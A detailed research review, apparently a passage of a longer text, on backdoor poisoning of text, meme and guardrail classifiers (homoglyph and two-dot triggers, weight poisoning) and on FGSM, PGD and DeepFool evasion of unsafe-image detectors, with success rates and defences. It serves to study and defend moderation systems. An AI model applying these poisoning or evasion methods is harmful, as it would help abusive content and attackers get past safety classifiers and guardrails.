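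Varied sentences work poorly unless they share such a style. When Li and colleagues added sentences drawn at random from 9,571 existing comments to 1% of the training data, the attack's success rate reached only 38%. It was 98% when they used a pool of 100 sentences, which the model could memorise.

How natural the generated sentences look is debatable. Li and colleagues measured fluency by perplexity, which is low when a language model predicts a text well. They calculated it with GPT-2, which was also the basis of their better generator, so that generator's output was bound to score well. Some of their printed examples repeat themselves or break off mid-sentence. They state in one place that the generated text replaces the second half of the comment, which could remove the insult. An attacker today could generate far more convincing sentences. But many ordinary users now write with the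 help of language models too, and a style that is common in clean comments would make a poor trigger, as the present perfect did.

An attacker can use a whole language as the trigger. The backdoored model in *BadLingual* (2025) produces inflammatory text when prompted in the chosen language, and a basic version of the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on the tasks it was built for. The experiment tested models that generate text, but a classifier with the same kind of backdoor might pass any abuse written in the trigger language, and the harasser would not have to add anything to the post.

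### Look-alike letters in toxic comments

The most detailed test on abusive content is the homoglyph experiment by Li and colleagues. They used the Kaggle toxic-comment data, keeping all 16,225 toxic texts and drawing an equal number of harmless ones to balance the classes. They set aside a tenth of the texts for testing, which left 29,205 for training. They then fine-tuned BERT (continued training the already trained model on the new task) for three passes through the data.

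Without poisoning, the classifier reached an AUC of 94.80%, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

To get toxic comments past the classifier, the attacker replaced between one and five neighbouring characters in toxic comments with homoglyphs, relabelled the comments as non-toxic and added them to the training data. The attacker injected 876 comments, equivalent to 3% of the 29,205 comments in the balanced training set. This is about 6% of the number of toxic comments in that set and 0.5% of the size of the original, unbalanced Kaggle collection.

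The attack success rate, the share of altered toxic comments that the classifier labelled non-toxic, depended on how many characters were replaced and where:

| Characters replaced | Start of comment | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.70% | 68.64% | 85.59% |
| 2 | 94.95% | 94.40% | 92.36% |
| 3 | 98.65% | 96.43% | 94.03% |
| 4 | 99.45% | 97.72% | 95.26% |
| 5 | 99.45% | 96.92% | 95.81% |

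The paper's summary gives a success rate of at least 97% at this injection rate, but only four of the fifteen combinations reached that figure. A two-character trigger was enough for a success rate above 90% in any position. One-character triggers worked less well, perhaps because a single look-alike does not always produce the unknown token. Position made little difference for triggers longer than one character, but it can matter more in other systems. When Li and colleagues attacked a translation model in the same way, a three-character trigger learned at the start of sentences succeeded 99.8% of the time at the start and 5.7% of the time at the end.

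Poisoning barely affected performance on clean inputs. AUC ranged from 94.21% to 95.32% across the fifteen poisoned models, and most scored slightly higher than the clean model.

The attack also worked with much less than 3% poisoned data. With three characters replaced at the start, 87 poisoned comments (0.3%) produced a success rate of 97.91%, and using ten times as many raised it by less than a percentage point. One person could easily write 87 comments, but would still need to get them labelled as harmless.

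Li and colleagues do not report how often a clean model misses the altered comments. An ordinary BERT might miss a comment without any backdoor when the replaced characters belong to the insult itself. The backdoor probably accounts for most of the attack's success, but it is impossible to tell how much from the reported figures.

### A backdoor that comes with the download

Most platforms download a pretrained language model and fine-tune it on their own labelled comments instead of training one from scratch. An attacker can therefore plant a backdoor without tampering with the platform's data, by publishing a pretrained model that already contains it. The attacker might present this model as a copy of a well-known one or as a version specialised for social media.

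The difficulty is that fine-tuning may erase the backdoor. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, worked out when this happens. Let L_P be the loss on triggered comments and L_FT the loss on the platform's training data. With learning rate η, one step of fine-tuning changes L_P by approximately

−η ∇L_P · ∇L_FT

This is the same product of gradients that TracIn uses to estimate influence. If the product is negative, a fine-tuning step raises L_P and weakens the backdoor. Kurita and colleagues therefore add a penalty, λ max(0, −∇L_P · ∇L_FT), when poisoning the model, where λ is the penalty's weight. This favours parameters that ordinary fine-tuning does not push away from the backdoor. The attacker doesn't have the platform's data, so they estimate ∇L_FT on a public dataset for a similar task.

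Attackers also link the trigger word to the target class from the start by replacing its vector with the average of the vectors for ten words typical of that class. Because the trigger is rare, it hardly ever appears in the platform's data, so fine-tuning leaves the new vector almost unchanged.

They tested the method with BERT on OffensEval, a collection of offensive and inoffensive social-media posts. They inserted three short nonsense words into each post they attacked. The table gives the share of toxic posts that the fine-tuned model labelled non-toxic. Plain poisoning means training on triggered examples without the penalty or the new vectors. In the columns for altered settings, the platform fine-tunes with a higher learning rate and smaller batches (fewer examples per step).

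| Data the attacker had | Plain, usual settings | Full method, usual settings | Plain, altered settings | Full method, altered settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The platform's own | 99.2% | 100% | 56.7% | 100% |
| Jigsaw comments | 74.2% | 96.7% | 57.1% | 81.7% |
| Other Twitter posts | 79.5% | 100% | 49.6% | 91.3% |

An unpoisoned model missed 7.3% of the same posts under the usual settings and 13.9% under the altered ones, so the backdoor causes most of these errors. With the full method and the usual settings, the F1 score averaged over both classes was between 79.3 and 80.9, compared with 80.2 for the unpoisoned model.

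The same method did much worse on spam emails, where it changed the label of only about 60%. Kurita and colleagues suspect that the emails were such obvious spam that a few added words could not outweigh the rest. A long and blatantly abusive post might resist a backdoor for the same reason.

Real names can serve as triggers, as well as nonsense words. In an experiment on film reviews, Kurita and colleagues used the names of five technology companies as triggers, and the classifier labelled every negative review as positive if it mentioned one of them.

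### Classifiers built on large language models

Most of these results come from studies published in 2020 and 2021, which used BERT and similar models. The evidence for newer classifiers is much thinner. Tong and colleagues include one relevant case, a guardrail model with about a billion parameters that checks whether prompts to a chatbot are safe. They poisoned 10% of its training data. The share of unsafe prompts that it labelled safe rose from 45.03% to 82.87%, while its clean accuracy stayed at 92.7%. (The paper's abstract gives 89%, which does not match its detailed results.)

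The 82.87% figure overstates the backdoor's effect, because the model already misclassified 45% of these prompts before the attack. If it still missed those, the backdoor made it miss about 69% of the prompts it had previously caught. That is still serious, but the attack used a far higher poisoning rate than Li and colleagues needed with BERT. Tong and colleagues did not test lower rates on the guardrail. On their grading model, a 1% poisoning rate was enough for a success rate of 81.2%, though the attacker fully controlled the poisoned data.

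A billion parameters is also small by current standards. Bowen and colleagues found that larger models tend to learn from poisoned data faster, which gives no reason to expect that size alone will help. Even a platform that only prompts a general model depends on whoever trained that model.

### Cleaning the text, scanning the model and retraining

The easiest defence is to remove the trigger before the classifier receives the post. A program can delete each word in turn and treat it as out of place if the perplexity of the remaining text drops sharply, as it probably would if "teapot" were deleted from the clown comment. The method should work against nonsense words, but it is unlikely to detect a company name in a sentence about that company, or fluent generated text. Abusive comments are also full of slang, nicknames and spelling mistakes, so the program would delete many harmless words.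 Tong and colleagues object to such editing for their grading models because it may treat honest users unfairly.

Homoglyphs are easier to deal with. Li and colleagues concede that a simple spelling check would filter out their altered words, though they did not measure this. They warn that the check takes time and could remove special characters used on purpose, such as those in formulas. A platform could instead convert each look-alike to the ordinary letter, using the Unicode Consortium's list of confusable characters, which Li and colleagues used to build their attack. Conversion removes the trigger because the model then receives "are" instead of the unknown token. The program would have to leave genuine Russian or Greek text alone, perhaps by converting only words that mix alphabets. In most English text, a platform can delete zero-width characters.

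A defender can scan the finished model for the trigger. Kurita and colleagues insert each word in the vocabulary into a sample of texts and record how often it changes the label. They compare this rate with the word's frequency in a large collection of books. On OffensEval, the triggers stood out as rare words that changed the label exceptionally often. They were harder to pick out on the spam data, where the attack had been weaker.

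Scanning a classifier's vocabulary one word at a time only finds single-word triggers. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words and 100 sample comments, the scan takes three million classifications. If the trigger is two words, there are about 450 million pairs to try on each comment. Li, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, designed a trigger made of several words for this reason.

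Chen and colleagues propose testing suspicious inputs instead of the whole vocabulary. They change the sentiment of a review, for instance by swapping its adjectives, and check whether the model's prediction changes too. If it doesn't, the review may contain a trigger. This test separated clean from triggered reviews well when the trigger was a fixed word or sentence, but less well when it was a misspelling. For an abuse classifier, the equivalent would be to add a plain insult to a comment the model has accepted. The model should then reject the comment unless it contains a trigger.

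Retraining on clean data has produced mixed results. In the OffensEval experiment, the altered settings considerably weakened plain poisoning, but the full method still succeeded at least 81.7% of the time. Li, Song and colleagues poison the model layer by layer to make the backdoor harder to erase, and report that earlier defences could not stop their attack.

Tong and colleagues had more success defending their grading model, on which the strongest attack worked 93.8% of the time. Further training on clean data reduced this to 6.25%, but the model's agreement with a reference grader fell from 45% to 35%. Including five worked examples in the prompt reduced the attack's success rate only to 75%. Merging, which averages the parameters of two models fine-tuned from the same original, worked best. The attack never succeeded on the merged model, and agreement with the reference grader rose to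 53.8%, even though both original fine-tuned models were poisoned.

They did not try any of these defences on the guardrail model. Merging would probably fail against a backdoor of the kind Kurita and colleagues describe, because both models would have inherited it from the same download. In that case the platform needs a trustworthy source for the download. A checksum can confirm that a file is the one its publisher released, but it does not protect against a backdoor that the publisher planted.

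## Backdoors in image and meme classifiers

An image classifier can learn a trigger much as a text classifier learns "teapot", except that the trigger is a mark in the picture. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg showed this in *BadNets* (2017) with images of handwritten digits. They copied some of the training images, brightened one pixel or a small pattern of pixels in the bottom right corner of each copy, and gave the copies a false label. They then trained an ordinary network on the originals and the copies. They ran the one-pixel attack for all 90 combinations of a true digit and a false one. Each time, the network gave the false label to at least 99.9% of the marked test images, while its error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

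Models learn such a mark easily because it always looks the same and comes with the attacker's label. Gu and colleagues had checked that the corner is dark in every clean digit. In a model that gives each pixel a weight, training on clean images therefore doesn't change the corner pixel's weight, just as training on comments without "teapot" doesn't change that word's weight. Khan and Abusaqer confirmed that simple models learn the association. They stamped a white square of 3 by 3 pixels on 5, 10 or 20% of their training images, and logistic regression then gave the attacker's label to at least 96.7% of the stamped test images. The random forest, which random label flips had hardly affected, did so for at least 99.2%, probably because the square misleads nearly all of its trees in the same way.

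Real photographs vary more than images of digits, and the trigger may appear in them at any size or angle. Gu and colleagues therefore also attacked a traffic sign detector, using a yellow square about the size of a sticky note as one of the triggers. The detector misclassified 90.3% of the stop signs with this square as speed-limit signs. It made the same mistake, with 95% confidence, on the researchers' photograph of a real stop sign with a yellow note stuck to it.

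In a second version of the attack, the network learned to give a random wrong label to signs with the yellow square, and its accuracy on them was 1.3%. A network trained without the backdoor scored 90.0% on clean signs and 82.0% on signs with the square, so the square alone accounts for about 8 points of the drop in accuracy and the backdoor for the rest.

An attacker who wants to get a mocking photograph past an abuse classifier would need a mark large enough to survive when the software shrinks the image. Shrinking a photograph from 1,200 by 900 pixels to 224 by 224 reduces each area of about 5 by 4 pixels to one pixel. A single bright pixel would practically disappear, but a sticker or a small logo would remain.

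### Getting a trigger into the caption

A meme detector's text path receives only the text that text-recognition software extracts from the picture. A coloured patch therefore does not reach it, and a trigger word reaches it only if the word is visible in the picture and the software recognises it.

TrojVQA, the attack introduced in *Dual-Key Multimodal Backdoors for Visual Question Answering* (2021), targets systems that answer typed questions about pictures. It works only when the picture contains a patch and the question contains a trigger word. In *Meme Trojan*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared TrojVQA with their own attack, which they call the first backdoor attack on hateful-meme detection. Their version of TrojVQA adds a conspicuous patch to the meme and the word "Consider" to the start of its caption. Researchers can add that word because they have access to the detector's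 text input, which ordinary platform users do not.

Wang and colleagues' own trigger is two dots at the end of the caption. They ruled out one dot and three dots because these are ordinary punctuation, a full stop and an ellipsis. A caption such as "Sam's fan club.." looks carelessly typed. The image path receives the dots as a small mark, and the text path receives them as two characters if the text-recognition software recognises them.

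A program finds the box around the caption and draws two white dots after the last word, each an eighth as high as the box. Ordinary punctuation might set off the backdoor by accident, since about 32% of the memes the researchers sampled contain dots. To prevent this, they train a second network to distinguish memes with the added dots from clean ones. For each meme, they turn this network's internal features into a dot-sized patch and blend 20% of the patch with 80% of the plain dot. The blended dots still look like dots, but they have a faint texture that real punctuation lacks.

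This texture can help only in the image path, because the text-recognition software turns textured and ordinary dots into the same characters. A genuine ".." might therefore still activate the backdoor through the text. Wang and colleagues do not report how often that happens. They judge the texture by its effect on clean accuracy. On Facebook memes with typed captions, clean accuracy across six detectors averaged 63.0% with textured dots and 61.6% with plain dots.

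An attacker could also draw a whole word into the picture. When Wang and colleagues tried this with words like "Consider", the attack succeeded at least 90% of the time on every detector. The main advantage of the dots is that people are less likely to notice them. The dots would probably also get past a filter that deletes words to see whether perplexity drops, because they lowered the average perplexity of the captions by 82, whereas "Consider" raised it by 65.

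### Results on three collections of memes

Wang and colleagues attacked six detectors. Five combine an image network with a language model in different ways, and the sixth, Mr.Harm, also learned from explanations written by a large language model. They used three datasets: Facebook's Hateful Memes, with 8,500 training memes; MAMI, with 8,000 about misogyny; and HarMeme, with 3,013, mostly about COVID-19 and American elections. The attacker poisoned 1% of each training set (about 85, 80 and 30 memes) and labelled the poisoned memes non-hateful.

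The number of false labels may have been even smaller. Wang and colleagues say they chose the memes at random from the training set. According to *Hateful Memes Challenge* (2021), 3,019 of the 8,500 Facebook training memes are hateful. If the random choice covered both classes, only about 30 of the 85 poisoned memes needed a false label. Someone who contributes a batch of labelled memes to a public dataset could supply that many, but an outsider whose memes go to honest annotators would still fail.

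The table shows the lowest and highest results among the six detectors. With typed text, the detector receives the caption exactly as the attacker intended, with no software reading errors. Automatic reading is closer to what a platform does.

| Memes and source of the text | TrojVQA, success | Meme Trojan, success | Meme Trojan, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, typed | 62.2–82.2% | 93.3–100% | 60.7–65.6% |
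| Facebook, automatic | 65.6–81.1% | 83.3–96.7% | 60.3–64.9% |
| MAMI, typed | 61.4–100% | 90.1–97.0% | 69.0–72.3% |
| MAMI, automatic | 21.8–35.6% | 47.5–55.4% | 68.8–71.9% |
| HarMeme, typed | 66.7–98.9% | 82.8–99.4% | 78.0–85.3% |
| HarMeme, automatic | 50.0–58.6% | 56.3–66.7% | 80.2–86.7% |

With automatic reading, Meme Trojan did better than TrojVQA on every detector except Mr.Harm on HarMeme. With typed text, TrojVQA was sometimes stronger. On MAMI, for example, it beat Meme Trojan on three of the six detectors.

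The attack depends heavily on the text that software extracts from the meme. In a separate test on Facebook memes, a trigger in the image alone succeeded between 65.6% and 82.2% of the time, and one in the text alone between 95.6% and 100%. If the text-recognition software misses the dots, the attacker loses the more effective half of the trigger. Wang and colleagues attribute the low success on MAMI to complicated captions and to this software, which often misses punctuation. Logos also interfere, because the program that places the dots may mistake a logo for part of the caption. The researchers found logos in 29 of 100 memes sampled from MAMI, 10 of 100 from HarMeme and 2 of 100 from the Facebook set. An attacker could avoid the logo problem by placing the dots by hand, but the platform's software could still miss them.

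The Facebook memes are also unusually easy to read automatically. Annotators rebuilt them by placing the text of real memes over licensed stock photographs, as *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) explains. The Pinterest memes collected for *Memes in the Wild* (Kirk, Jun and colleagues, 2021) included screenshots of conversations and text on plain backgrounds. Reading them automatically introduced errors into the captions and made the detectors less accurate. The results for MAMI and HarMeme, whose memes come from social media, are therefore a better guide to what an attacker could expect on a platform. But poor reading doesn't make a detector safe, because an attacker can exploit the same weakness without poisoning by making the caption harder to read, as *HateProof* (Aggarwal, Mathew and colleagues, 2023) shows.

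### Hateful memes the detector would have missed anyway

The six poisoned detectors labelled only 60 to 66% of clean Facebook memes correctly, mostly because the task is hard. Kiela and colleagues deliberately included harmless memes that share a picture or a caption with a hateful one, so that classifying a meme requires relating its picture to its caption. Their unpoisoned multimodal models were 61.5% to 69.5% accurate, and people were 84.7% accurate. Wang and colleagues give no results for unpoisoned detectors. Compared with Kiela and colleagues' figures for similar models, the poisoned Late Fusion detector was 0.4 points less accurate, VisualBERT about 1 point and ViLBERT 4.6 points, though the versions and settings may have differed.

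A detector this weak misses many hateful memes even without a trigger, and these misses inflate the attack success rate. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, gives the usual definition of that rate, which does not subtract these misses.

The share of hateful memes that unpoisoned detectors miss varies widely between tests. *Feels Bad Man* (2022) reports a recall of 69% for VisualBERT in one test, so it missed 31%. A simple fusion model in *Towards a Robust Framework for Multimodal Hate Detection* (2025) had a recall of 33.6%, apparently for the hateful class, so it missed about 66%.

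Meme Trojan's lowest success rate on Facebook memes with automatic reading was 83.3%. If the detector would have missed 31% of the memes anyway, the backdoor got (0.833 − 0.31) / 0.69, or about 76%, of the rest through. If it would have missed 66%, the backdoor got about half of the rest through. For the highest success rate, 96.7%, these shares are about 95% and 90%. The backdoor therefore clearly worked on Facebook memes, but the weaker results are hard to interpret. On MAMI with automatic reading, a 50% success rate could mean that the backdoor changed the label of fewer than a third of the memes the detector would otherwise have caught.

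It is also unclear which memes Wang and colleagues counted. In their main results for Facebook memes, all the success rates are multiples of 1/90, allowing for rounding, which suggests that they tested about 90 memes, although the test set contains several hundred hateful ones. The rates for HarMeme are multiples of 1/174, but if 26.21% of its 354 test memes are hateful, as in the whole collection, only about 93 are. If the 174 inputs are separate test memes, some were harmless from the start, and the detector's correct answers on those counted as successful attacks. The researchers may instead have pooled three runs of 58 memes each.

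### A repair that broke the detector

Wang and colleagues tested one defence, Neural Polarizer, on poisoned VisualBERT detectors. This defence adds a small trainable layer to the model to filter traces of the trigger out of the internal features. They used two layers, one for the image features and one for the text features.

On MAMI, the repair reduced Meme Trojan's success rate to 26.7%, with a clean accuracy of 66.6%. Half of the MAMI memes are hateful, so a model with that accuracy gets a third of them wrong anyway, and the remaining successes may be ordinary errors. On HarMeme, the success rate was still 57.5% after the repair, with a clean accuracy of 76.8%. Before the repair, the success rate was 98.9% with typed text and 66.1% with automatically read text. The paper doesn't specify which kind of text it used in the tests after the repair, so it is hard to tell how much the repair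 achieved on HarMeme.

On Facebook memes, the attack still succeeded every time after the repair, and clean accuracy was 50.9%. The repaired model most likely labels almost every meme harmless, in which case the trigger no longer matters. *Detecting and Mitigating Hateful Content in Multimodal Memes with Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that 490 of the 1,000 memes in the test set are hateful. A model that labeled every meme harmless would therefore have an attack success rate of 100% and an accuracy of 51.0%, just one meme more than the repaired model got right. Wang and colleagues instead conclude that the trigger blends so closely with the harmless features that the layers cannot remove it. Without separate error rates for hateful and harmless memes, we cannot rule out that the model guesses on clean memes and still responds to the trigger, but that detector would be useless too.

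The repair also ruined the other two Facebook detectors. Clean accuracy was 49.0% for the TrojVQA model and 47.8% for the model with plain dots, and the attacks succeeded only 16.7% and 24.4% of the time. A model that called every meme hateful would have an accuracy of 49.0%. These two models apparently failed in the opposite direction, by flagging too many memes, so their low attack success rates are not evidence that the repair removed the backdoor.

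*BadCLIP++* (2026), a study of backdoors in models that match pictures with captions, reports a similar result. One defence reduced the attack's success rate to 0.37%, but accuracy on clean inputs fell to between 15 and 20%.

### Attacks and defences since Meme Trojan

No later study appears to have planted a backdoor in a detector of hateful memes or unsafe images by poisoning its training data. Cerreta and Costa (2026), in *Everyone's a little bit racist*, describe a "backdoor" in a deployed classifier of unsafe images, but they use the word differently. Without poisoning any training data, they search for changes to photographs of faces that make the classifier's scores differ between demographic groups, then use those scores to infer a person's group. This attack does not help anyone get a harmful image past the classifier.

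A newer attack on general vision-language models could make the text-recognition step unnecessary. These models convert words and pieces of a picture into the same kind of vector and pass them to one language model. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Skin*, start with a model that already has a backdoor triggered by a certain word. They then calculate a small change to a picture so that one of its pieces produces nearly the same vector as the trigger word. The language model responds as it would to the trigger word, although neither the caption nor the picture contains it.

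If the attack in *Under the Skin* worked on an abuse classifier, an attacker could plant the trigger in text and later use it in a picture with no visible mark. However, the attacker would have to know the model's parameters, which a platform that fine-tunes its model privately does not reveal. *Under the Skin* tests the attack on models that generate text, not on moderation.

Defences against simple image triggers have improved, at least on standard test datasets. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) notes that researchers study ordinary image classification most because its datasets are readily available. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) compares eight defence set-ups. Seven reduced the success rate of a BadNets patch to 2.7% or less, and the eighth left it at 34.1%. In *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026),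 the HARVEY defence reduced the patch's success rate to 0.58% even with 20% of the training data poisoned, while clean accuracy stayed at 92.1%. Less obvious triggers are harder to remove. Against Blend, which mixes a pattern into the picture, none of those eight set-ups brought the success rate below 32.3%.

Most work on vision-language models concerns other tasks. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) tests a defence against six attacks on models that caption pictures or answer questions about them. In its tests, the attacker normally poisons 10% of the training data, ten times the rate in *Meme Trojan*.

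For memes, a platform could begin by removing repeated punctuation from the recognised text. This would take the dots out of the text path, which seems to be the more important one, and require almost no resources, but it would not stop a trigger made of words. *Meme Trojan* suggests a more thorough method but does not test it. A vision-language model would describe the picture and rephrase the caption, an image generator would draw a new picture from the description, and the detector would judge the new meme. This would probably remove small marks, but it might also remove the insult. For example, the empty chair captioned "Sam's fan club" could become a picture of a tidy room with the words "A club for people who like Sam".

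## Small pixel changes: FGSM and DeepFool against image classifiers

A backdoor trigger, such as the two dots that Wang and colleagues added to captions, works only on a model trained on poisoned data. In evasion, the attacker calculates a change to the picture without altering the model. The attacker uses gradients, as in training, but keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise the loss. The attacker therefore needs the model's parameters, or has to prepare the picture on a surrogate model and hope that it also fools the target.

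### A fixed budget: FGSM and PGD

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy published the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) in 2014. The attacker first sets a budget ε, the most that any pixel value may change. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss with respect to pixel value i, and δᵢ the change to that value. For small changes, the loss rises by about Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ. This sum is largest when every value moves by the full ε in the direction of its gradient:

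δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ)

The loss then rises by about ε Σᵢ |gᵢ|. The attack changes values with a small gradient as much as the others, because the budget limits each value separately and changing one less would not allow a larger change to another.

Suppose an image has only three pixel values, each between 0 and 1. The classifier multiplies them by the weights 0.6, −0.4 and 0.2, adds the results and subtracts 0.1. If the total is above zero, it labels the image "abusive". (The classifier would normally convert this total into a score between 0 and 1, with zero becoming 0.5.) If all three values are 0.5, the total is 0.3 − 0.2 + 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.1, so the classifier flags the image.

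The correct label is "abusive", so the loss rises when the total falls. The attacker therefore lowers the values with positive weights and raises the one with a negative weight. With ε = 0.1, the image becomes (0.4, 0.6, 0.4) and the total is 0.24 − 0.24 + 0.08 − 0.1 = −0.02. The total has fallen by 0.1 × (0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2) = 0.12, and the label flips to "harmless". With ε = 0.05, the total would have fallen by only 0.06, and the label would have stayed "abusive".

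FGSM thus tests whether a given budget suffices. The test is exact for a classifier like this one, but a neural network's gradient changes as the image changes, so one large step can fail even when the budget suffices. Suppose the total depends on a single pixel value v as 40(v − 0.45)² − 0.05. At v = 0.5 it is 0.05. FGSM with ε = 0.1 moves v to 0.4, where the total is again 0.05, so the image is still classified as "abusive" although the total is negative for much of the range between 0.4 and 0.5.

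Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

x′ₙ₊₁ = Clip(x′ₙ + α · sign(gₙ))

Here x′ₙ is the image after n steps, gₙ is the gradient at that image and α is the step size. Clip moves any value more than ε from the original back to the limit. In the last example, a first step of 0.025 changes v to 0.475 and the total to −0.025, so the attack succeeds. On the three-value image, four steps of 0.025 produce the same image as FGSM, because the weights never change.

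A failed FGSM attack is therefore weak evidence that the budget was too small. A failed PGD attack is better evidence, but PGD can also get stuck. Some versions of PGD start from a random point within the budget, so the attacker can retry from a different one.

### The smallest sufficient change: DeepFool

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) looks for the smallest perturbation that changes an image's predicted label, without setting a limit on the perturbation's size in advance.

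If the classifier is linear, the images with a total of exactly zero form a flat boundary, and the shortest way to it runs along the weights. Write f(x) for the total and w for the weights. The change that reaches the boundary is

r = −f(x) w / ‖w‖²

and its length is |f(x)| / ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. In the example, ‖w‖ = √(0.36 + 0.16 + 0.04) ≈ 0.748, so the boundary is 0.1 / 0.748 ≈ 0.134 away. The change is (−0.107, +0.071, −0.036), which gives the image (0.393, 0.571, 0.464) and a total of zero.

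DeepFool's change is shorter than FGSM's, which has a Euclidean length of 0.1 × √3 ≈ 0.173. But DeepFool changes the first value by 0.107, while FGSM changes each value by only 0.1 and could have reached the boundary by changing each by 0.083. Which change is smaller depends on whether one measures the overall length or the largest change to any single value.

For a neural network, DeepFool replaces the curved boundary with a flat approximation calculated from the gradient at the current image, steps to it, and repeats until the label changes. With a single pixel value, this is Newton's method for finding a zero. If the total is v² − 0.16, the true boundary is at 0.4. Starting from 0.5, the first step leads to 0.41 and the second to 0.4001. With many values and a complicated boundary, DeepFool may reach a part of the boundary that isn't the nearest, so its result is an upper limit on the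 smallest change that would alter the label.

An attacker also needs to go slightly past the boundary, which is why the method has an overshoot setting. Ordinary image files store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so if the attacked image lies only just past the boundary, rounding when the file is saved could move it back across.

### Why 150,528 tiny changes add up

The three-value example needed changes of about a tenth of the full brightness range. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and FGSM changes the total by ε multiplied by the sum of the weights' absolute values. Suppose each weight is 0.002 or −0.002 and the total is 1.8, which gives a score of 0.86. Changing one value by 0.01 changes the total by only 0.00002. If the attacker changes every value by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the total, the total falls by 0.01 × 0.002 × 150,528 ≈ 3.0. The new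 total is −1.2 and the score is about 0.23, although no value has changed by more than 2.6 of the 255 brightness levels.

Random noise of the same size has almost no effect, because its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. Its typical effect grows with the square root of the number of values, which is about 388 here, so it would be about 0.008 instead of 3.0. A network is not linear, but a linear approximation is often accurate enough over such short distances for the attack to work.

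### Tests on nudity, violence and hateful images

Students can try both fixed-budget attacks, FGSM and PGD, but not DeepFool, in ADVANCE Labs' *Adversarial Attack on Cyberbully Detection Models Lab*. They receive a ResNet50 network with its parameters and a small set of images in five categories: neutral pictures, drawings and three kinds of sexual content. They use the two attacks to try to make the network classify the sexual images as safe for work. They then raise ε step by step, plot how accuracy falls and check when the changes become visible.

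Despite the title, the network detects sexual content. Sexual images can be used to harass someone, but this network doesn't have to recognise threats or mocking gestures. Slides from the same project, ADVANCE Labs' *Adversarial Attacks on Cyberbullying Image Detection Models*, use threatening pictures as their example.

The lab's software normalises the images by dividing each value by about 0.23. A step of 0.1 added after normalisation therefore changes the picture by only about 0.023, or six brightness levels, so ε is hard to interpret without its scale. The lab's formula also pushes an image away from its correct category without choosing a new one. If the network distinguishes all five categories, the image might only move from one kind of sexual content to another. To get it accepted, the attacker would need a targeted version that lowers the loss for "neutral".

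The lab has its students take the measurements themselves. The best source of published figures on several classifiers is *UnsafeBench* (2024), by Qu, Shen and colleagues. They collected about 10,000 real and AI-generated images, labelled as safe or as belonging to one of eleven unsafe categories, including hate, harassment, violence and sexual content. For each of seven freely available classifiers, they drew three samples of 500 correctly classified images and attacked them with ε = 0.01. The table gives the share of real images that each classifier mislabelled after the attack.

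| Classifier | Categories it covers | Random noise | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | nine, including hate and harassment | 0.0% | 50.3% | 99.8% | 83.0% |
| MultiHeaded | five, including hate and violence | 0.0% | 29.3% | 99.9% | 67.9% |
| Stable Diffusion's filter | sexual | 0.0% | 39.7% | 100% | 95.3% |
| NSFW Detector | sexual, harassment | 0.1% | 39.7% | 99.9% | 57.7% |
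| NudeNet | sexual | 0.0% | 89.5% | 100% | 90.8% |
| LLaVA | all eleven | 5.5% | 21.6% | 28.8% | 54.2% |
| InstructBLIP | all eleven | 0.5% | 37.9% | 52.8% | 83.7% |

PGD defeated the five conventional classifiers almost every time, with changes that few people would notice. Qu and colleagues average each classifier's resistance over all four columns, which makes the conventional classifiers look stronger than they are. NSFW Detector scores 50.7% by this measure, but about half of that comes from its resistance to random noise, which no attacker with access to the parameters would use.

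They also conclude that building on a large pretrained model makes a classifier more robust, because NudeNet, which was trained from scratch, did worst. That holds for FGSM, but against PGD the other four conventional classifiers, which all use the pretrained model CLIP, did just as badly.

DeepFool looks for the smallest change, but its figures are lower because in many cases it failed to find one within the limit of 0.01 that Qu and colleagues also applied to the other attacks. PGD's results show that such a change existed for nearly every image.

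LLaVA and InstructBLIP are general vision-language models that answer in words, and a second model sorts their answers into "safe" and "unsafe". The attacker has to steer the wording of the answer, which is harder to calculate. PGD changed only 28.8% of LLaVA's verdicts, but DeepFool changed 54.2% within the same budget, so the low PGD figure reflects the weakness of the attack more than the robustness of LLaVA. The true share of vulnerable images could be higher than 54.2%. LLaVA and InstructBLIP both date from 2023, and the study could not attack the strongest model it tested, GPT-4V, because OpenAI does not publish its parameters.

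Most classifiers were easier to fool with AI-generated images. FGSM's success rate against Q16 rose from 50.3% to 68.7%, and against Stable Diffusion's filter from 39.7% to 64.7%. Qu and colleagues found that the classifiers were less confident about these images, which means they lie closer to the decision boundary and need a smaller change to be misclassified. This could help a harasser who generates a mocking picture instead of taking a photograph.

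The figures count both unsafe images that the attack made the classifier miss and safe images that it made the classifier flag. There is no separate figure for harassment. Without an attack, the average F1 score for harassment images was only about 0.43 across the five classifiers that cover the category, so many of these images would get through unaltered.

Evtimov, Howes and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Evaluation of Multimodal Models under Realistic Gray Box Assumptions*, used PGD to attack detectors trained on Facebook's Hateful Memes dataset. They changed only the picture, not the caption, and counted only memes that the detector had labelled correctly before the attack. An attacker with full access flipped the label on 98% of these memes, while random noise of the same magnitude flipped 5 to 8%.

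Even with full access to the detectors, changing characters in the caption flipped at most 30% of predictions. This is surprising at first because these detectors rely heavily on the caption, but a caption has only a few dozen characters to change, and people must still be able to read it.

Attackers do not always need full access to a detector. Some of the detectors used a publicly available object detector, without retraining it, to turn the picture into features. An attacker can download that object detector and alter a hateful meme's picture until its features resemble those of a harmless meme's picture, without knowing anything about the layers that combine picture and caption. This fooled the detectors 45% of the time. A platform can block this particular attack by retraining its image network and keeping the result private.

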